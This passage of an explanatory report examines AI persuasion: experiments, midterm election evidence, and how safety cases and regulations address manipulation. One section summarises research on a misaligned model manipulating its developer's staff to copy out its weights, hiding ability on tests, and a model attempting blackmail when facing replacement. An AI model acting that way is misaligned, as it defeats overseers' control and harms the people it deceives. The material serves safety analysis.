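Lies do not seem to persuade better than the truth, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make more claims may run short of true ones. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 per cent of the time when told to provide information, and 78 per cent of the time when given other instructions. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai add that gaps in a model's knowledge can spread errors unevenly between political sides, even when it is told to be truthful.

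### How well people guard against persuasion

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues argued in 2010 that people have ways of protecting themselves against misinformation, which they called epistemic vigilance. Listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already believe. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Mercier has since argued that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose, and that propaganda succeeds mainly when it tells people what they want to hear.

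The experiments partly support this. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to move people from a misconception about economics to the view that most economists share. It persuaded them less if they saw it as politically biased. They were vigilant about the source, as Sperber and his colleagues would predict, but in this case their vigilance made them less likely to give up a mistaken belief.

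People seem to be much worse at judging individual claims, given the correlation of 0.05. Knowing that they face a persuader does not fully protect them either. Participants in experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and it often succeeded. In research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labeling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

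Mercier's view may still hold outside the laboratory, where people can ignore a persuader altogether, as when a voter deletes a political text message. Experiments don't allow this, since paid participants have to take at least two turns in the conversation.

### Elections after the warnings

Before the 2024 American presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) covered similar warnings a month before the 2026 midterms, and noted that the 2024 election "was supposed to be" the first AI election. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued that fears about AI in elections went beyond the evidence. Misleading material was already plentiful before AI made it cheaper to produce, and more of it has no effect unless voters see and believe it.

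CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that spending on AI-generated political advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million by 2026, mostly for Republicans. One video showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Both men won in a Democratic landslide that many polls had predicted.

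Their victories don't show that the advertisements had no effect. El-Sayed might have won by more without the video. If AI advertisements had moved half a per cent of voters in a race that Democrats won by six points, nobody could tell from the result. A campaign could measure the effect by showing an advertisement only in randomly chosen districts, but it would have little reason to publish the findings. The polls don't settle the question either, because an advertisement that changed people's minds in September would have changed the polls as well as the votes. The midterms do count against the stronger warnings that AI would disrupt an election or overwhelm voters' judgement.

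There is better evidence that covert campaigns failed to reach people. The research firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Cyabra, which monitors social media, examined about 274,000 posts on six races in five states and estimated that roughly one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*. Yet real users accounted for 99.8 per cent of views on X, which suggests that the fake accounts had much less influence than their number of posts implies. Cyabra had no evidence that they changed anyone's vote. Experts told CNA that some operations may remain undiscovered.

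Voters also encountered AI through chatbots and search summaries. In a Pew survey, only 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the midterms (Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). In the conversations that researchers have studied, people mostly asked factual questions, such as when the election was, and seldom asked whom to vote for. According to a consultants' trade body, at least 38 per cent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary (Hindustan Times, *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*). These summaries reach more people than chatbots do, but readers spend only seconds on each, compared with a quarter of an hour in the persuasion experiments.

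Estimates of chatbots' accuracy on election questions vary widely. One researcher found that chatbots correctly answered about 92 to 95 per cent of the questions they responded to on voting times, places, methods and eligibility, with worse results in Spanish. But Hindustan Times reports that when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think-tank, tested the main chatbots on simple facts about the midterms, more than a quarter of the answers were false, out of date or incomplete. Counting incomplete answers as failures may explain part of the difference. A wrong polling date can keep someone from voting without changing their opinions, so persuasion experiments would miss this harm.

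Election results would also not show a gradual loss of trust. Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies deepfakes at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNA that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented. He considers the erosion of trust in institutions a bigger threat than changed votes. To test whether AI erodes trust, researchers would have to track trust over many years and separate AI's effect from that of everything else that lowers it.

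### From one conversation to a whole country

An AI system can be very persuasive in an experiment and still have little effect on a country, because most people never have the conversation. Suppose that a campaign sends messages to 10 million people. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the effect can shrink:

| Stage | Share of the previous stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| Receive a message | – | 10,000,000 |
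| Engage in a conversation | 5% | 500,000 |
| Change their view | 4% | 20,000 |
| Keep the new view | One third | About 6,700 |

Only about one in 1,500 of the people reached ends up with a lasting change of view.

Experiments usually begin at the second stage, since they pay people to engage. Hackenburg and colleagues call engagement a critical bottleneck, because long conversations full of facts work best and it is unclear how many people would choose to have them. Those who would may also be unusual, since someone willing to argue with a chatbot about taxes for 14 minutes probably already has firm opinions about taxes.

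The figure of 4 per cent is much lower than the result of the 2026 study, in which 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI. But participants may have hardly thought about some of those policies, and candidates in a national election are more familiar. If voters' preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every voter moves four points in the same direction, 4 per cent of them cross the midpoint. Fewer will cross if most voters are near either end, as they tend to be in a polarised country.

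In the study by Lin and colleagues, roughly a third of the effect remained after a month or more. If only 14 per cent remains, as in the follow-up to the 2026 experiments, the number falls to 2,800. But a campaign that reaches people just before the vote doesn't need the effect to last, and could benefit from all 20,000.

If 6,700 people switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by about 13,400 votes, which could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But in a state with 5 million voters, 13,400 votes is only 0.27 per cent, and most elections are not that close. An opposing campaign with the same tools would also win back some of those voters. The net effect depends too on what the chatbot conversations replaced, which might be a misleading television advertisement or no political message at all.

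The result depends most on how many people engage, which varies far more than persuasive skill. Doubling a system's persuasiveness doubles the final number, but raising engagement from 5 to 50 per cent of the audience multiplies it by ten. Repeated conversations might also increase the effect, or each might add less than the last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

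A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to find an audience. About 21 million people, or 8 per cent of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, asked a chatbot about the midterms. If every one of those chatbots had quietly favoured the same party, about 280,000 people would have changed their views lastingly at the rates assumed above. That estimate is probably too high, since most people asked simple factual questions and some would have noticed the bias. It is still about 40 times the figure for the campaign, although the chatbots are no more persuasive.

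The evidence from elections so far therefore shows mainly that outsiders struggle to get voters' attention. It is much less reassuring about companies that already have that attention, or about anyone who could secretly influence those companies' models. Hindustan Times describes dozens of apparently AI-generated websites that pose as local newspapers and are designed to trick chatbots into covering certain candidates favourably. Whoever set up the sites can reach voters through chatbots those voters already use.

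Outsiders can't estimate this risk well without knowing how many people ask a chatbot about politics and what it tells them. Saifuddin calls researchers' reliance on social media companies for such data "problematic". Even someone who thinks minds are hard to manipulate therefore has a reason to place the burden of production on the companies, because only they can supply the records.

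## What a safety case for AI influence would have to show

A reviewer could learn from conversation records what a chatbot told its users, but not what they would have believed without it. A factory press that closes on someone's hand has visibly failed, but when a voter changes her mind after talking with a chatbot, other people can't see whether it manipulated her or taught her something.

### Harm without an accident

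Suppose 10,000 voters chat with a model about gardening, and 5,000 of them then say they support a party. Another 10,000 chat with it about politics, and 5,400 then say they support the party. If researchers assigned the voters to the two groups at random, the political conversations probably won the party about 400 supporters, but nobody can tell which supporters those are. The supporters themselves may not know, because people whose beliefs shift typically construct a justification afterwards, if they notice the shift at all, as Ginis and Klein write in an opinion piece on protecting minds from AI.

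Chatbots that are each within a safety limit may also cause harm together. Suppose a regulator lets each chatbot shift the gap between two candidates by up to 20,000 votes, and five companies release chatbots that each shift it by 15,000 votes in the same direction. Every company has a sound safety case, but together the chatbots shift the gap by 75,000 votes.

Honest persuasion requires many of the same skills as manipulation. A chatbot helping someone stop smoking and a swindler both have to work out what the person believes and which objections he will raise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect that lasted two months. Ginis and Klein add that the same systems can just as easily persuade people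 to adopt such theories. A high score on a persuasion test therefore doesn't distinguish a good teacher from a dangerous manipulator, and a developer that wanted to argue that its model is unable to manipulate people might have to sell one that explains things badly.

A safety case also needs a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change people if doing so increases its reward in training. None of the four criteria is enough alone. A definition based on covertness would miss open blackmail, and one based on harm would miss a chatbot that lied to people for their own good.

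Incentives can produce manipulation that nobody planned. In another study that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, models trained to get good ratings from users learned to give harmful encouragement to vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, a test with 100 people has a 13 per cent chance of including none of them.

Realistic tests need human participants. Having one model play the victim of another is inexpensive, but testers would then have to show that the simulated victim reacts as a person would. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a test with people. Researchers record each person's attitude, then randomly assign people to a condition without AI or to one of two with AI, which differ in whether the steering is explicit. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, check whether behaviour changed, and debrief everyone. They measure how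 well manipulation works separately from how often the model attempts it. A safety case needs both figures, because a model that rarely tries to manipulate people may be very good at it when someone asks it to.

### A model that manipulates its developer's staff

Dassanayake and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic method for including manipulation in safety cases. They consider a narrower danger than election interference, in which a misaligned model, one pursuing a goal contrary to its developer's, works inside the company that built it and tries to get employees to help it escape. This suits a safety case better because it can end in a definite failure, such as an employee copying the model's weights to an outside server.

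In their example, the top claim is that the model will not get its own weights out of the company, perhaps with a limit of one chance in a million per year. The argument then divides into escape by hacking and escape by manipulation. They sort manipulation into three types:

- Incentivisation changes what the target stands to gain or lose, through bribes or blackmail.
- Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or values, either with reasons or by exploiting emotions and biases.
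- Deception gives the target a false belief, either through a false statement or by leaving something out.

The list includes persuasion with apparently good reasons. For instance, an employee might sincerely come to believe that the model deserves moral consideration and that the company's safety measures wrong it. Dassanayake and colleagues take no position on whether such a belief would be true. If the employee then copies the weights without permission, the company can still call that a failure, because it decided in advance who may copy them. Voters, however, may choose any candidate, so a reviewer can't judge a chatbot's influence on an election by the result alone.

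Even inside a company, the failure may be gradual. A model that assists with safety research could earn the staff's trust and then ask for slightly wider access each month, always with a plausible reason. By the time someone copies the weights, the staff may no longer think of copying them as a breach.

A developer can argue that the model is unable to manipulate staff, that controls would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Dassanayake and colleagues divide inability arguments into direct and indirect ones. They consider current evidence for the third argument, that the model wouldn't try, largely insufficient.

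A direct argument would rest on tests in which the model tries to manipulate people in realistic settings and fails. Testers first have to remove the model's reluctance, for example by using a version that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, or by training it further to manipulate. They also compare it with human manipulators. According to Dassanayake and colleagues, nobody had tested by July 2025 whether a model could manipulate people in pursuit of a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. That result is evidence about the model's willingness to try, but it doesn't show how often a real engineer would give in.

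An indirect argument needs no human participants. The developer argues that the model lacks an ability it would need for any attack, and supports this with scores on standard tests. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three such abilities:

- Situational awareness, such as knowing where its weights are and which employees can reach them.
- Strategic planning, including adapting a plan after a setback.
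- Theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

They consider this argument weaker because it also assumes that the list covers every way an attack could succeed. Strength in one ability may also make up for weakness in another. A model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation. The automated search described earlier made chatbots more persuasive by predicting which reply would be most persuasive, without any long-term plan.

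The indirect argument has also become harder to make. In 2025 Dassanayake and colleagues could point out that leading models had only basic knowledge of themselves and struggled with long plans. A year later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Few developers could now base a safety case on their models' inability to plan.

Both arguments fail if the model does badly on purpose. This is a particular problem when testing for manipulation, because deceiving the testers is itself manipulation, so a very good manipulator might score the same as a very bad one. One proposed check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. A model that lacks an ability should get steadily worse, while one that is hiding it may improve at first because the noise disrupts the hiding. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend several such checks but warn that these do not yet provide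 complete assurance.

For models that could manipulate staff, they propose monitoring conversations, controlling what passes between model and employees, and strengthening the staff's own defences.

### The price of 99 per cent confidence

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a passing score, 99 per cent confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1 per cent of the time on each task. As in the stricter of the two brake tests described earlier, a model at this limit must have no more than a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck. Its chance of having no successes in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, which is at most 0.01 when n ≥ 4,602.9, so the testers need 4,603 trials without a single success for every task. The 76,977 people in the largest persuasion experiments would be enough for 16 tasks if each took part in one trial.

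Whether a developer can afford this depends on how long a realistic trial takes:

| Length of one trial | Participants' time for one task |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 1,150 hours |
| One working day | About 21 working years |
| Three months | About 1,150 years |

Paying participants £15 an hour for the 15-minute version would cost about £17,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. But a 15-minute trial can't test whether a model could gain an employee's trust over three months. Three-month trials with engineers on £100,000 a year would cost about £115 million per task, and the developer would struggle to find 4,603 suitable engineers at any price.

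The developer could reuse people, but it would learn less from each trial. Suppose 100 people each take part in 46 trials. If some people are easy to manipulate and others are nearly immune, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than to 4,600. If no manipulation succeeded in 100 independent trials, the developer could rule out only success rates above about 4.5 per cent.

A model can also fail the test even though it meets the limit. If it succeeds once in 2,000 attempts, half the permitted rate, it has only a 10 per cent chance of completing 4,603 trials without a success. The testers could plan a test that allows one success, but it would need about 6,600 trials.

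Passing would still not establish the top claim. If the model tried once to manipulate each of 1,000 employees, with a 0.1 per cent chance of success each time, it would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is far more than one chance in a million per year. The company needs another premise, such as a rule that two people must approve any transfer of the weights. If the model has to manipulate both, and its chances with each are independent, its chance of success falls to one in a million per attempt. However, the chances may not be independent, because an employee the model has persuaded may then persuade the other.

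Ethics limits these tests more than money does. Testers can't threaten to reveal a participant's real secrets or ruin his career, so they can study blackmail only in a weakened form. They should also get participants' consent, but someone who expects manipulation may be more guarded than a busy employee. If testers conceal the purpose, they have to explain it afterwards, and this may not reverse every effect.

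Testers can stop at the first success, so a dangerous model would manipulate few people during testing. A model that succeeded 5 per cent of the time would need only 20 trials on average to succeed once. To show that a model is below the limit, testers have to run thousands of attempts to manipulate people, nearly all of which fail. An ethics committee would have to decide whether the resulting confidence justifies that many unpleasant conversations.

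### What developers and lawmakers presume about manipulation

The beta version of OpenAI's safety policy tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the category in April of that year and did not list it among the risks that need further research. OpenAI explained that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It added that the policy covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion does not meet the criteria. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion by setting rules for its models' behaviour, restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

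Under the policy, a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi finds only the last criterion to be a technical reason for excluding persuasion. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave out a harm that people can deal with after it starts, but argues that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo by then. The definition of severe harm may matter as much, since someone could steal an election without injuring anyone. Persuasion may also be hard to measure, because realistic tests need people. A company that tracks only the risks it can measure presumes safety for those on which evidence is hardest to get.

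OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets European and Californian rules. It lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. For the other three, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and describes three levels of capability, but it does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing models beforehand.

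There is a good argument for monitoring, because a campaign that uses hundreds of accounts may show up in the company's records but not in any single test conversation. But monitoring starts only after voters have begun using the chatbot. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has treated models as above the risk threshold because it couldn't rule that out. It can't do the same for manipulation until it sets a threshold.

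In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. The company told Axios that its tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes the threshold as exploratory. It argues that security measures for such a model's weights should not greatly hold back innovation, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. People would have time to respond, however, only if someone were measuring the harm as it developed.

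Google treats a model that reaches none of its thresholds as safe enough to release. Once a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company requires a safety case before general release. It also sets earlier alert levels. The developer therefore has to argue for safety only after its own tests have found that a model is at or near the threshold.

By contrast, developers who follow the European code of practice must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and keep adding safeguards until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), which lists harm to fundamental rights and democratic processes among the code's concerns. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) says developers will often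 need state-of-the-art methods unless they can conclusively rule out the risk with simpler ones. But the code is voluntary, and each developer judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The AI Act itself bans some manipulation outright. The text of Article 5, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, has several conditions:

1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
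2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans certain practices to protect fundamental rights and the Union's values, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The bans have applied since February 2025, and authorities judge each case separately. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a company can break the ban on manipulation without intending to manipulate anyone. However, the Act's *Recital 29* states that common and lawful commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

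To enforce the ban, an authority has to show that people would otherwise have decided differently. It could not show this for any one of the 400 voters in the earlier example. The ban also covers groups, so the authority could use an experiment, but it would probably need the company's help to run one on the same version of the chatbot.

| Rule | Position on manipulation | What happens when evidence is missing |
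|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | No longer tracked | The policy does not hold up release |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Listed, without a threshold | OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework, 2026 | Exploratory threshold | Google may release the model unless it finds that the model has reached the threshold |
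| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers must always assess it | The developer must still judge the risk acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Ban on certain harmful techniques | The authority cannot establish a violation |

### A chatbot released before an election

A company wants to release a chatbot eight weeks before a national election between two parties. It expects 1 million voters to ask the chatbot about politics. The figures in this example are invented.

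Under a presumption of safety, the case might look like this:

- Top claim: nobody has shown that the chatbot seriously distorts voters' decisions.
- Evidence: reviewers read 3,000 test conversations and found no attempt to steer anyone. The company forbids political manipulation, and it knows of no serious incident with the previous version.
- Open doubts: reviewers may miss a slant spread over many answers that each look fair. Nobody has measured whether users change their minds. Outsiders may have planted misleading websites for the chatbot to find.

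The company can release the chatbot, because critics have raised doubts without proving any of them. All the company's evidence is about what the chatbot wrote, not its effect on people.

Under a presumption of vulnerability, the company has to claim something that a test could refute:

- Top claim: until polling day, the chatbot will change either party's support among people who ask it about politics by less than one percentage point. It will give false voting instructions in fewer than one answer in 1,000, and the company will find and withdraw any seriously slanted version within a day.
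- Evidence: a randomised trial measures the effect on support. The chatbot answers 3,000 realistic questions about voting without an error. In a drill, one team secretly installs a slanted version on a closed copy of the service, and another team finds it within a day.
- Open doubts: eight weeks of use may have more effect than the one conversation in the trial. Paid participants may differ from real users. The chatbot may push some people towards each party, so that the effects cancel.

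One percentage point of 1 million users is 10,000 people. The gap between the parties would change by 20,000 votes if they all switched in the same direction. If the chatbot is neutral, the company needs about 43,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a shift that large in either direction. If it asks people whom they support both before and after the conversation, and the first answers closely predict the second (a correlation of 0.9), about 8,000 people in each group are enough. At £5 per person, the two groups would cost £80,000.

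The trial can't resolve every doubt. A chatbot that moved 3 per cent of users from left to right and 3 per cent from right to left would pass, because each party's support would be unchanged. The company could detect this by also comparing how many people in each group switch in each direction. A reviewer might accept the doubt about paid participants if the measured effect is far below the limit, but not if it is close.

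| What happens | Presumption of safety | Presumption of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The trial rules out a shift of one point | Release | Release, if the other evidence holds |
| The trial finds a shift of at least four points | Withhold political answers | Withhold political answers |
| The best estimate is 0.8 points, but anything from −0.1 to 1.7 is plausible | Release | Withhold political answers |
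| The trial is unfinished on the release date | Release | Withhold political answers |
| A newspaper finds that 15 of 20 answers favour the same party | Keep answering while critics look for proof of harm | Stop political answers until the company explains the result |
| The company improves the model three weeks before the vote | Install the new version | Keep the tested version or repeat the trial |
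| Researchers ask for conversation records | The company may refuse | The company must supply them, with users' identities protected |

The presumption matters only when the trial gives no clear answer. If the plausible range runs from −0.1 to 1.7, a reviewer who presumes safety will point out that it includes zero, so the trial has not proved an effect, while a reviewer who presumes vulnerability will point out that it extends above the limit. A neutral chatbot whose answers were equally likely to favour either party would favour the same party in 15 or more of 20 answers about 4 per cent of the time, so the newspaper's result suggests a slant but does not prove one. Even a real slant would not prove that any voter had changed sides.

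Switching off a chatbot's political answers is much cheaper than delaying its release. Suppose that delaying the whole release until after an election would cost £5 million, switching off political answers for eight weeks would cost £200,000, and a seriously distorted election would do £100 million of harm. Nobody can properly price an election, but the comparison depends less on that figure than on the difference in cost between the two precautions. If the company could only delay, delaying would be better than a full release when the chance of a serious flaw was above about 4.8 per cent. If switching off political answers would remove the danger, that would be better than a full release when the chance was above about 0.2 per cent. Reviewers whose estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3 per cent would therefore all reject a delay and switch off political answers.

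A filter would miss some conversations, since a user can ask about hospital waiting times without mentioning a party. It would also block some accurate answers and might send voters to worse sources. The company should count these effects as part of the £200,000. If the filter removed only half the danger, the threshold would rise to about 0.4 per cent, still below every reviewer's estimate.
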